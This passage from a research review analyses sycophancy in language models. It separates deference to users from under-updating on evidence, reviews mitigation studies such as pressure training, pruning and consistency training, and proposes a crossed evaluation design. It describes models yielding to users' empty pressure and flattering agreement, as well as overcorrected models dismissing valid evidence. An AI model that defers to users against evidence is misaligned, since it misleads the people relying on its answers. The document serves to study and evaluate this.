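| AQuA (word problems) | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.7 / +15.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

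On EX-FEVER, pressure training reduced yielding to empty pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced corrections by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the note came from the user. On a separate set of questions, the untrained model had yielded on 91 percent of its right answers and corrected 80 percent of its wrong ones. If the two sets of questions were similar, the trained model still yielded to empty pressure about 58 percent of the time but accepted good evidence only about 26 percent of the time.

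On AQuA, where the note was a worked solution, corrections fell by 18.3 points when the solution was worded neutrally and by 53.2 points when it began with "I think", marking it as the user's. The model had apparently learned to discount what users say, even when they show their working.

Pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, it also made corrections less frequent, counting any fall with either version of the note, however small. With the neutral note, corrections fell by more than 10 points in only four cases, all of them Llama models on EX-FEVER or AQuA. Corrections did not fall in the other three of those 12, which were Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA and Gemma 3 4B on AQuA. The four combinations where yielding was not reduced all involved Qwen3 8B, which had yielded least before pressure training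 and yielded more after it on every set.

The pressure examples can explain the losses without a shared cause. The user is always wrong in these examples, so a model can satisfy every one of them by never changing its answer, without learning when a change would be right.

### Corrections that may have been deference

The large loss on EX-FEVER has another possible explanation. A true-or-false question has only two answers, so a model that switched after every message would abandon every right answer and correct every wrong one. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B came close to doing this. Some of its corrections may therefore have come from the same tendency to switch that made it abandon right answers, and had little to do with the note.

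If so, pressure training removed the deference that had made the model look responsive to evidence, and did not damage its use of evidence on these questions. The 26 percent that remained would be closer to how well the model had used the notes all along. The model's deference and its weak response to evidence would then have been compensating errors.

Ma and colleagues don't report how often the model changes a wrong answer after an irrelevant note, or a right answer after a supporting note. Those results would settle the question by showing how many corrections come from the reflex. A model that reads a supporting note, for example, should keep its right answer. Training also lowered the model's accuracy on EX-FEVER by 7.1 points when there was no second message, and neither explanation accounts for that drop.

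### What joint training shows

The results of joint training are hard to explain if a single readiness to change answers controls both yielding and correction, because adding examples that teach resistance should then have reduced corrections. On EX-FEVER, joint training kept most of the reduction in yielding and lost no corrections. On three of the four question sets, Llama 3.1 8B corrected more answers after joint training than after evidence training alone.

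However, the method was unreliable. Across the four models, joint training improved one rate but worsened another in 7 of the 16 combinations. With Llama 3.1 8B on AQuA, for instance, it increased yielding by 11.1 points.

Evidence training tests the opposite repair, improving the response to evidence without treating the deference. It increased corrections in 13 combinations, but in 7 of them something else got worse, usually yielding. On TruthfulQA, yielding rose by 20.7 points. Hyland and Albarracin's model predicts this kind of side effect, because a lower penalty for changing one's mind strengthens the response to both evidence and social reward. On PopQA, though, the same training reduced yielding.

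Ma and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism inside the models. On TruthfulQA, they listed the 50 neurons most involved in yielding and the 50 most involved in correcting, and found that 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists. This overlap is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because they measured both behaviours against a prompt with no second message. A neuron that responds to any second message could therefore appear on both lists.

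They then tried to steer the models by adding a vector to their internal state. When they removed the part that the yielding and correcting vectors shared, the number of settings that helped corrections without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The changes were small. In the best setting for Gemma, the model kept about four more of its 39 right answers.

### Interventions aimed only at the user

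In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues reduced models' deference to users and then measured whether the models also became less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 was less willing than Claude Sonnet 5 to accept suggestions from either users or credible sources. This suggests a link between deferring to users and updating on reliable sources, but Opus may simply have been surer of its first answers. Changing the behaviour of one model at a time avoids this problem.

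The simplest treatment was an instruction at the start of the prompt. One version told the model to avoid being overly agreeable, and another told it not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back". Although both mention only the user, models that became less likely to follow users also became less likely to follow reliable sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two open models, which the researchers also treated by steering.

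Instructions meant to reduce deference can also harm answers to questions on which nobody has expressed a view. When Llama 3.1 8B was given the instruction about agreeableness, the share of answers it changed under user influence fell from 57.4 to 21.8 percent, but its accuracy on a broad set of exam questions fell from 57.0 to 35.9 percent. Qwen2.5 7B lost 10 points on the exam questions and hardly became less deferential. These losses don't show under-updating, because the exam questions contain no new evidence.

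### Removing a thousand weights

The researchers' most precise treatment was pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and both open models have billions of them. To choose which to remove, the researchers collected 512 sycophantic replies from each model. They estimated the effect of removing a weight w as

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

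where ℓ is a measure of how improbable the model finds the sycophantic reply. A large positive value means that removing the weight should make such replies less likely. After protecting the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, they removed the 1,000 with the highest scores, about one in ten million.

None of the examples used to choose the weights mentioned any source other than the user. The table shows how far a claim shifted the log odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning.

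| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Right answer from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |

Pruning weakened the effect of every kind of claim. In Llama, it did more harm than good by this measure, because it reduced the effect of a reliable source's correction by 53 percent and that of a user's mistake by only 35 percent. The result was better in Qwen, where the effect of a correction fell by 25 percent and that of a mistake by 42 percent.

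Suppose the model in the running example lost the same shares of its response to evidence and its deference as Llama or Qwen did. Before the losses, it answers 0.75 alone, 0.90 with an agreeing user and 0.50 with a disagreeing one. With Llama's losses, these answers would become 0.63, 0.77 and 0.45, all further from 0.90 even though the model would be less sycophantic. With Qwen's losses, they would become 0.70, 0.81 and 0.55, so only the answer to the disagreeing user would improve.

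General damage to the models doesn't explain the results. Llama's score on the exam questions barely changed, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size didn't change its deference. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39 percent of the weights chosen in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave overlaps of 85 and 70 percent, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights.

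Another result limits what the pruning shows about under-updating. The researchers gave the pruned models a few texts labelled with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", then asked them to label a new text. To succeed, a model has to infer from the prompt what the labels mean. Pruning hardly affected Llama's accuracy, and Qwen's rose slightly, though each test had only 100 items. The pruned weights seem to help a model accept an answer that someone states, but not to help it learn from information in general.

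The running example may therefore exaggerate the harm. A textbook that gives the answer as B is a different kind of evidence from a buyer asking when to pick up a car, and pruning might weaken the model's response to one but not the other.

### When reasoning reduces deference

Training older models to disagree caused similar losses. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a hint from the user, who named the right answer but said they weren't sure. The table shows how often three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, accepted the hint.

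| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

The fine-tuned models rejected most of the correct hints. Beigi and colleagues don't give figures for the untreated models, so the size of the loss is unknown. The step-by-step prompt is the closest comparison because it doesn't change the model's weights.

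The researchers' own method, SMART, explores many lines of reasoning for each question, credits the steps that make the model more certain of the right answer, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reason that way. SMART made Qwen2.5 much better at both resisting false claims and accepting correct hints. The original model's accuracy was 56.7 percent, but it fell to 11.5 percent when the user's question contained a false claim. With the false claim present, accuracy was 21.6 percent after anti-sycophancy fine-tuning and 50.3 percent after SMART.

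A hesitant hint with no argument is weak evidence, so a high acceptance rate isn't necessarily good. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5 accepted 73.3 percent of correct hints but scored only 7.5 percent when users made false claims, which suggests that it accepted nearly anything. SMART's results are more encouraging because the model did well in both tests. It had probably become better at checking what the user said, which a model can do when it gets a second attempt at an exam question.

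### Copying the answer given without the user

A developer can also reduce deference by training a model to behave as though the user had expressed no opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the model answers a plain question. The researchers then add a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer, and train the model to give its original reply to the new prompt. The second method trains the model's internal state, instead of its words, to match what it was without the remark.

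Both versions reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first version did not lower accuracy on ordinary exam questions, as expected if the biases are separate. But those questions give the models no new evidence, so accuracy on them does not show whether the models' use of evidence changed.

Consistency training would preserve any under-updating in the model's original answer. The model in the running example answers 0.75 by itself, so it would learn to answer 0.75 whatever the user thinks. That would improve the answer for a user who disagrees, up from 0.50, but worsen it for a user who agrees, down from 0.90, because the method removes the deference and keeps the under-updating. This follows from how the training works, though Irpan and colleagues didn't test it. They acknowledge that the method relies on the model behaving well without the added text, and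 that it could teach models to ignore too much.

The method also treats the user's remark as irrelevant. That is correct when the user is uninformed, but a user who is right three times in four provides evidence that a perfectly consistent model would discard.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that related methods can strengthen a fault that is already stable. They first made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both methods above. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42 percent of runs reduced the sycophancy.

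Part of Africa and Mani's explanation concerns methods that generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. They prove that if higher-scoring answers are more often sycophantic, choosing the best of several never reduces sycophancy, and neither does increasing the number of answers to choose from. Under-updating could become entrenched in the same way. If a model consistently gives an answer that updates too little, a method that rewards agreement among its answers would not push it to change.

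### Training on Bayes' rule

One way around this problem is to train the model only on answers that use the evidence well. Atwell and colleagues did something close to this with a method called BayesSFT. From each of their three tasks, they took the 200 items on which Llama 3.2 1B's answer came closest to its Bayesian benchmark when the prompt contained no opinion. They then trained the model to give those answers whether the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion. A second method, BayesDPO, trains the model to prefer whichever of two possible posteriors is closer to the benchmark.

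Both methods significantly reduced the model's Bayesian error in every condition when the researchers sampled each answer five times. Their effect on deference was less straightforward. The table gives the shifts in log odds, first for direct questions and then for five samples. The total compares the user's opinion with no opinion, and the last column compares the user's opinion with the third party's.

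| Model and method of asking | Total shift | Shift from third party | Extra shift from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, direct | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| BayesSFT, direct | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.120 |
| BayesDPO, direct | 0.696 | 0.294 | 0.408 |
| Untreated, five samples | 0.505 | 0.170 | 0.350 |
| BayesSFT, five samples | 0.774 | 0.564 | 0.217 |
| BayesDPO, five samples | 0.344 | 0.178 | 0.161 |

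After BayesSFT, the user's opinion still more than doubled the model's odds in direct questions. Sycophancy, as measured by the extra shift in the last column, fell by about 90 percent, but mainly because the third party's opinion, which had previously had almost no effect, became nearly as influential as the user's. With five samples, the total shift rose by half.

The wording of the direct questions may explain this. The two prompts with an opinion differ only in who holds it, while the prompt without an opinion is worded differently. Training could have taught the model to treat the two similar prompts alike without teaching it to ignore opinions.

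It isn't clear whether the remaining deference still hid under-updating. When the BayesSFT model started below the benchmark on direct questions, the user's opinion reduced the error by 0.032 according to the main results but increased it by 0.068 according to the appendix. The results for five samples conflict in the same way. BayesDPO is more promising because it reduced both the error and the total shift, but Atwell and colleagues don't separate the error measured without a user's opinion into under-updating and over-updating.

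The Bayesian training by Qiu and colleagues fixed updating more thoroughly. But their flight-booking task contained no user opinions, so the training's effect on deference is unknown.

### A repaired prior and an unrepaired posterior

Atwell and colleagues also found that adjusting only the priors increased the models' Bayesian error. They matched the priors to how often the outcomes occurred, which roughly halved the priors' average Brier score for direct questions, from 0.30 to 0.16. But Bayesian error fell only when they adjusted the posteriors too.

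In the car example, suppose deals happen in 60 percent of the cases where the model's prior is 0.40. Correcting the prior to 0.60 raises the benchmark from 0.80 to 0.90. If the model's posterior stays at 0.60, its error grows from 0.20 to 0.30. The correction multiplies the prior odds by 2.25. Multiplying the posterior odds by the same factor raises the posterior to 0.77 and reduces the error to 0.13.

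This second adjustment doesn't improve the model's use of evidence, though. It multiplies both the answer's odds and the benchmark's odds by the same number, so the two still differ by a factor of 2.67, as they did at the start. The error in probability is smaller only because the same ratio of odds corresponds to a smaller difference between probabilities near 1. The adjustment doesn't remove deference either. With direct questions, GPT-4o mini's shift towards the user was 0.398 before the adjustment and 0.402 after.

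### Partly separate biases

The biases are partly separate, because a single readiness to change can't explain why joint training often reduced yielding while increasing corrections, or why SMART made models better at both resisting false claims and accepting true ones. But they also overlap, since instructions and pruning aimed only at deference to users also weakened the influence of reliable sources. Both biases seem to depend on how willing a model is to adopt an answer that someone else supplies. Crude treatments reduce this willingness whoever is speaking, while training with examples of both good and bad reasons to change can make a model more selective.

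It is less certain whether this willingness has much to do with under-updating. In most of these experiments, the "evidence" gives the answer or comes close to it, such as a worked solution or a textbook's verdict. In the car example, the buyer's question only makes a deal more likely, and the model has to judge by how much. Of these researchers, only Atwell and colleagues tested how a treatment for deference affects the use of evidence like the buyer's question.

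None of the studies covered here removes each bias separately and then both together while comparing the model's probabilities with a Bayesian benchmark. Ma and colleagues come closest with their three kinds of training, but they count changed answers. That count could stay the same even if training lowered a model's probability for the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60.

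## How to design an evaluation that detects compensating errors

A single average error isn't enough to tell a sound model from one whose biases cancel. As before, the error in log odds is s × u − (1 − c) × e, where c is the response to the log likelihood ratio e and s is the response to the user's stance u. One measured error gives one equation with two unknowns, c and s. When the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the user agrees with it, the error is zero both for a sound model (c = 1 and s = 0) and for the biased model in the running example (c = 0.5 and a user factor of 3). Adding more items of the same kind won't help tell the two models apart.

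A more varied test doesn't help if the researcher still reports one number. Suppose the evidence supports the claim, opposes it or is absent equally often, and the same is true of users' views. A model that only under-updates (c = 0.5) and a model that only defers (by a factor of 3) then have the same root mean square error in log odds, 0.90. The researcher can't tell from that number whether the model should respond more to evidence or less to users.

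Counts of changed answers also mix two quantities, the model's starting preference for the right answer and how far the user shifts it. If a user's assertion lowers the log odds of the right answer by 2, a model that starts at 1 will switch and a model that starts at 3 won't, although both defer equally. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured the two separately in 56 open models. Chatbot training made models more robust mainly by strengthening their preference for the right answer. Among models without that training, larger ones had a stronger preference for the right answer but were slightly more sensitive to pressure, and a count of changed answers would have merged these opposite effects.

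### A crossed design

The solution is to vary the evidence and the user's view independently. In one version of the car example, the prompt states that half of all negotiations end in a deal, then describes one remark by the buyer and how often buyers make it.

| Buyer's remark | Frequency when there is a deal | Frequency when there is no deal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when to pick up the car | 45% | 5% | 9 |
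| Mentions the weather | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Mentions plans to see another car | 5% | 45% | 1/9 |

The remark about the weather is better than no remark, because the buyer's silence can also be evidence. If the transcript is complete and the buyer never asks about picking up the car, the likelihood ratio for not asking is 0.55/0.95, or about 0.58.

Each of the three transcripts goes into five separate chats. In the first, the user says they can't tell whether there will be a deal. In the second, they say they believe there will be one, and in the third, that they believe there won't. In the other two, the user can't tell but reports that a friend believes one or the other. The prompt states that both people have read only this transcript. This makes 15 prompts per item, all with the same sentence giving the evidence, unlike in *BASIL*.

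The table shows the predicted answers for the sound model and the biased one.

| Likelihood ratio | Sound model, any user view | Biased model, user expects a deal | Biased model, user can't tell | Biased model, user expects no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The two models give the same odds in three of the nine cells. In two of these the user agrees with the evidence, and in the third there is neither evidence nor opinion. In the other six cells, the biased model's odds are wrong by a factor of 3, or by a factor of 9 where the user contradicts the evidence.

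The sound model also ignores the friend's opinion. If that opinion moves the biased model as far as the user's does, it generally tends to adopt claims. If the biased model's answers stay at 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, its deference is specific to the user.

A model that ignored all opinions would pass this test, so some items should involve a user with a known record. If the prompt states that the user is right three times in four and judges independently of the transcript, a sound model multiplies the odds of a claim by 3 when the user endorses it and divides them by 3 when the user rejects it. The test should also include other strengths of evidence, such as likelihood ratios of 3 and 81, because the biased model's errors cancel exactly only at a ratio of 9.

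Items that state frequencies give an exact benchmark, but they test only whether the model can combine numbers, which the strongest models already do almost perfectly. A second set should omit the frequencies, so that the model has to judge for itself how strong the evidence is.

### Wording that changes with the condition

Crossing the conditions doesn't help if something else changes with them. *SycEval* reported that users' objections had more effect before the model answered than afterwards, with a sycophancy rate on its mathematics questions of 61.75 percent for early objections and 56.52 percent for late ones. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that at the two weakest of the four strengths of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. They added a late version that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to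 50 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, early objections had less effect than late ones in three of five tests, the opposite of what *SycEval* reported.

Even the instruction on how to format the reply can affect how often a model abandons right answers. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question and changed its wording slightly, the share of right answers abandoned rose by 19.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 3B and fell by 7.8 points for Qwen3 4B, on the same 36 questions. A benchmark with one fixed template could therefore give a misleading comparison of two models.

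The condition in which the user says they "can't tell" controls for wording. De Marez and colleagues' results suggest that this statement should have little effect. In their experiments, details such as the user's profession changed fewer than 1 percent of answers when the prompt endorsed no option, compared with 17 to 55 percent when it endorsed a wrong one.

### Separating the two slopes

A regression on log odds estimates the response to evidence and the response to the user at the same time:

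stated log odds = starting level of the item + c × e + s × u + t × v.

Here v is the friend's stance, coded the same way as the user's, and t is the model's response to it. Each item has its own starting level, which absorbs the prior. Botas and colleagues do the same for each claim when they calculate the Pander Score.

When every combination occurs equally often, c and s can be calculated from simple averages. Leaving the friend aside, the biased model's log odds, averaged over the three user views, are 1.10 when the likelihood ratio is 9 and −1.10 when it is 1/9. The difference of 2.20 is half the 4.39 change in e, so c is 0.5. Averaged over the three kinds of evidence, the log odds are 1.10 when the user expects a deal and −1.10 when the user expects none. Half that difference is s, so s is 1.10, the log of 3.

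If the user always sides with the evidence and the only ratios are 9 and 1/9, e and u always change together, and the regression can estimate only their combined effect, c + s/2.20. For the biased model this is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as for a sound model. If users side with the evidence 90 percent of the time, the regression can separate the two effects, but it needs about 2.8 times as many items to reach the same precision as with evenly split users.

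The ratio s/c is 2.20 for the biased model. This is the natural log of 9, so an uninformed user's assertion moves the model as far as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. An answer format that shrinks every shift by the same proportion would lower both c and s but leave this ratio unchanged.

The formula assumes that the two effects add up in log odds. A researcher can test this by adding an e × u term, and can allow for stronger reactions to disagreement by estimating separate effects for users who expect a deal and users who don't. Both require a test that includes users who agree with the evidence and users who disagree with it.

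### How many items and replies

The precision of the slopes depends on how much the replies vary and how much the slopes differ between items. Suppose the random variation in a reply has a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, so that a model whose typical answer is 0.75 mostly answers between 0.52 and 0.89. Suppose also that c varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.3, and s with one of 0.5. These are assumptions, and a small pilot should replace them. With n items, k replies to each prompt and the nine combinations of evidence and user view,

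variance of the estimate of c = (0.3² + 1/(29k)) / n,

where 29 is the sum of e² over the nine prompts. For s, 0.5² replaces 0.3² and 6 replaces 29. The table gives the resulting 95 percent margins of error.

| Items | Replies per prompt | Total replies | Margin for c | Margin for s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 900 | ±0.07 | ±0.13 |
| 100 | 5 | 4,500 | ±0.06 | ±0.10 |
| 500 | 1 | 4,500 | ±0.03 | ±0.06 |

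On these assumptions, 100 items are plenty to distinguish a c of 0.5 from a c of 1. For the same total number of replies, adding items improves precision much more than collecting more replies to each prompt. The items must differ in substance, since ten versions of the same negotiation are closer to repeats of one item than to ten separate items.

A few repeats are still worthwhile because they can reveal a model that ignores the evidence half the time and uses all of it the other half. Repeats matter more when the model picks an answer instead of stating a probability. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies to each prompt because a model that gives in 20 percent of the time usually keeps its answer, so a single reply with the randomness turned off would suggest that it never gives in. With five random replies to a given question, there is a one-in-three chance that none would show the model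 giving in. With 20, the chance is about 1 percent.

### Noise in the stated likelihoods

When the prompt leaves out the frequencies, the researcher has to ask the model for its likelihoods, and the answers contain random error. This error makes c look smaller than it is. On average, the regression multiplies the true slope by

variance of e / (variance of e + variance of the error).

With likelihood ratios of 9, 1 and 1/9 in equal numbers, the variance of e is 3.2. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1, which means the stated likelihood ratio is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7. The multiplier is then 0.76, so a sound model would appear to have a c of 0.76 and the biased model a c of 0.38. The same problem affected the slopes published alongside the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

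In the crossed design, this noise doesn't bias s, because the user's view is unrelated to the evidence. But if users usually side with the evidence, the regression attributes part of the evidence's effect to the user. Suppose users side with the evidence 90 percent of the time, the ratios are always 9 or 1/9, and the noise is the same. The noise alone would then make a perfectly sound model appear to have two compensating errors, a c of 0.63 and a 1.9-fold shift in the odds toward the user's view.

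An evaluator can correct the estimate by asking for the likelihoods twice, in separate chats. The correlation between the two sets of log ratios estimates the multiplier. In the crossed example it would be about 0.76, and dividing 0.38 by 0.76 gives the true value of 0.5. This corrects only errors that differ between the two chats. If the model makes the same misjudgement both times, the two sets will agree on it and the error will remain.

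To avoid likelihoods of exactly 0, the researcher should use a format that allows very small values, and report how many items remain unusable.

### What to report

The most useful results are the average signed error in each cell, the slopes c and s with their margins of error, and the net error alongside each bias's contribution. When the likelihood ratio is 9, the contributions for the biased model, in log odds, are as follows.

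| User's view | Error from under-updating | Error from deference | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a deal | −1.10 | +1.10 | 0 |
| Can't tell | −1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Expects no deal | −1.10 | −1.10 | −2.20 |

The first row would look perfect if the report gave only the net error. Because the researcher chooses the cells in advance, they don't need to sort items by the model's first answer or set aside separate replies for sorting.

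### Testing a mitigation

To check whether a treatment for deference has damaged a model's use of evidence, the researcher should measure how the model responds to evidence when nobody expresses an opinion, before and after the treatment. A successful treatment lowers deference (s) without moving the response to evidence (c) further from 1.

This comparison needs enough items to detect a loss. Suppose replies vary as much as before, and the treatment's effect on c varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.2. Detecting a fall of 0.1 four times out of five then takes about 190 items with one reply per prompt, or about 65 with five. A smaller test may find no significant change only because it is too imprecise, so the researcher should decide in advance how large a fall would be acceptable and pass the treatment only if the margin of error rules out a larger one. Gupta and colleagues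 use a similar test, called an equivalence test, before concluding that a change of wording has no effect.

The evaluation should also present the evidence both as a neutral fact and in the user's message, as Ma and colleagues did when they counted warranted corrections.

### How existing benchmarks compare

No benchmark covered here includes the full crossed design, though several include parts of it. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven widely used assistants on 600 multiple-choice items from eight subject areas. It pressured them with an expression of doubt, an appeal to authority or an explicit wrong suggestion, each in three fixed wordings. It also measured "correction selectivity", the ability to accept right suggestions while resisting wrong ones. Sinha found that willingness to change answers did not by itself make a model selective.

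Selectivity is a better target than how often a model abandons its answers, but a model can be selective without judging the suggestions. Suppose any suggestion shifts the log odds by 2 towards the answer it names. If the model favours its right answers by 3 and its wrong answers by 1, it will accept every right suggestion and reject every wrong one. Right and wrong suggestions move the model equally, so the selectivity comes entirely from its greater confidence in its right answers.

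The 600 items in *SycoBench-600* come from 272 question stems. If items that share a stem get similar results, a margin of error that treats all 600 as independent will be too narrow. If they always get the same result, the correct margin is about one and a half times as wide.

The moral test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* varies which side of a conflict the user is on. It comes from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that uses forum posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. Some conflicts appear in two versions, with the sides reversed. A model that absolves the narrator both times counts as sycophantic, so for these pairs the researcher doesn't need to know who was right.

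The table compares the benchmarks with the crossed design.

| Evaluation | Evidence | Opinions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BASIL* | Absent, or mostly for the claim | User or third party for the claim | Probability |
| Ma and colleagues | Note supporting the right answer | User favours a wrong answer | Changed answers |
| Botas and colleagues | Removed from the prompts | User ranges from sceptical to convinced | Slope in log odds |
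| De Marez and colleagues | None | User or others favour a wrong answer | Shift in log odds, changed answers |
| Sinha | None apart from the suggestion | Doubt, authority, right and wrong suggestions | Selectivity, resistance to pressure |

*BASIL* comes closest because it measures both responses as probabilities. For most items, it fills four of the 15 cells. One has no evidence and no opinion, and the other three have supporting evidence with no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the user's opinion. The existing data from these cells are enough to estimate c and s roughly, subject to the noise in the likelihoods and the changes of wording. They don't cover cases where the user contradicts the evidence, which is where the biased model does worst.

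### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It includes a sycophancy score from an automated audit, in which one AI model sets up simulated situations in about 4,100 sessions and another scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen traits. The card defines sycophancy as "Unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition" and reports that the new model is less sycophantic than earlier ones.

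A lower score could mean less flattery or fewer needless apologies, with no change in deference. The score also depends on whether the judge considers the agreement excessive. When a user is right, agreement will rarely look excessive, even if the model would have given far too low a probability on its own. The audit could therefore easily miss deference that cancels an under-update. One of its listed traits covers motivated reasoning, but none measures how much a model updates on evidence.

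The card also reports results from MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure from a user or a developer's instructions contradicts the belief it stated without pressure. MASK doesn't test whether that original belief properly accounts for the evidence.

Anthropic measures one possible side effect of reducing sycophancy, an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone that it calls "wet blanket" behaviour. Mythos 5.1 did worse on this than Mythos 5. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more wet-blanket replies. Publishing both scores is useful because a developer could lower sycophancy just by making a model more negative. But a model could have a discouraging tone without responding weakly to evidence, and vice versa.

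### Judging by outcomes alone

A developer might reasonably object that users need accurate answers and don't care how the model arrives at them. If the test has the same mix of users and evidence as real use, the average error on the test is also the average error users will experience. Repairing only one of the two biases could then make the product worse. Scoring answers against real outcomes also doesn't rely on the model's own likelihoods.

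Deference that offsets under-updating in testing can make a model less accurate in use if the mix of users or questions changes. Suppose a developer tests a model that under-updates and defers to users. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, and 95 percent of the simulated users side with it. The model's root mean square error in probability is 0.09, compared with 0.15 for a version without the deference, so the developer keeps the deferential model. If only 70 percent of real users side with the evidence, that model's error rises to 0.22, while the other version's stays at 0.15. On questions with no evidence, the deferential model is off by 0.25 whenever the user has a view, and the other version has no error.

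Developers acknowledge that their tests don't match real use. Anthropic notes that its simulated scenarios are not a sample of real deployments and that its audit scores are useful mainly for comparing models. OpenAI built one set of safety tests from conversations its existing models handled badly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on those tests do not represent average traffic.

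A good outcome in a single case can also be luck. As *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* points out, credible evidence sometimes supports the wrong answer and unsupported assertions are sometimes true, so scoring by outcome would penalize some sensible updates and reward some deference.

A developer can use the slopes c and s to predict the error for a new mix of users and evidence, as in the 70 percent calculation above. The prediction assumes that the slopes stay the same, but models tend to defer more on assigned tasks than in conversation, so the developer should measure the slopes separately for each kind of request. The developer can then check the predictions against real outcomes.
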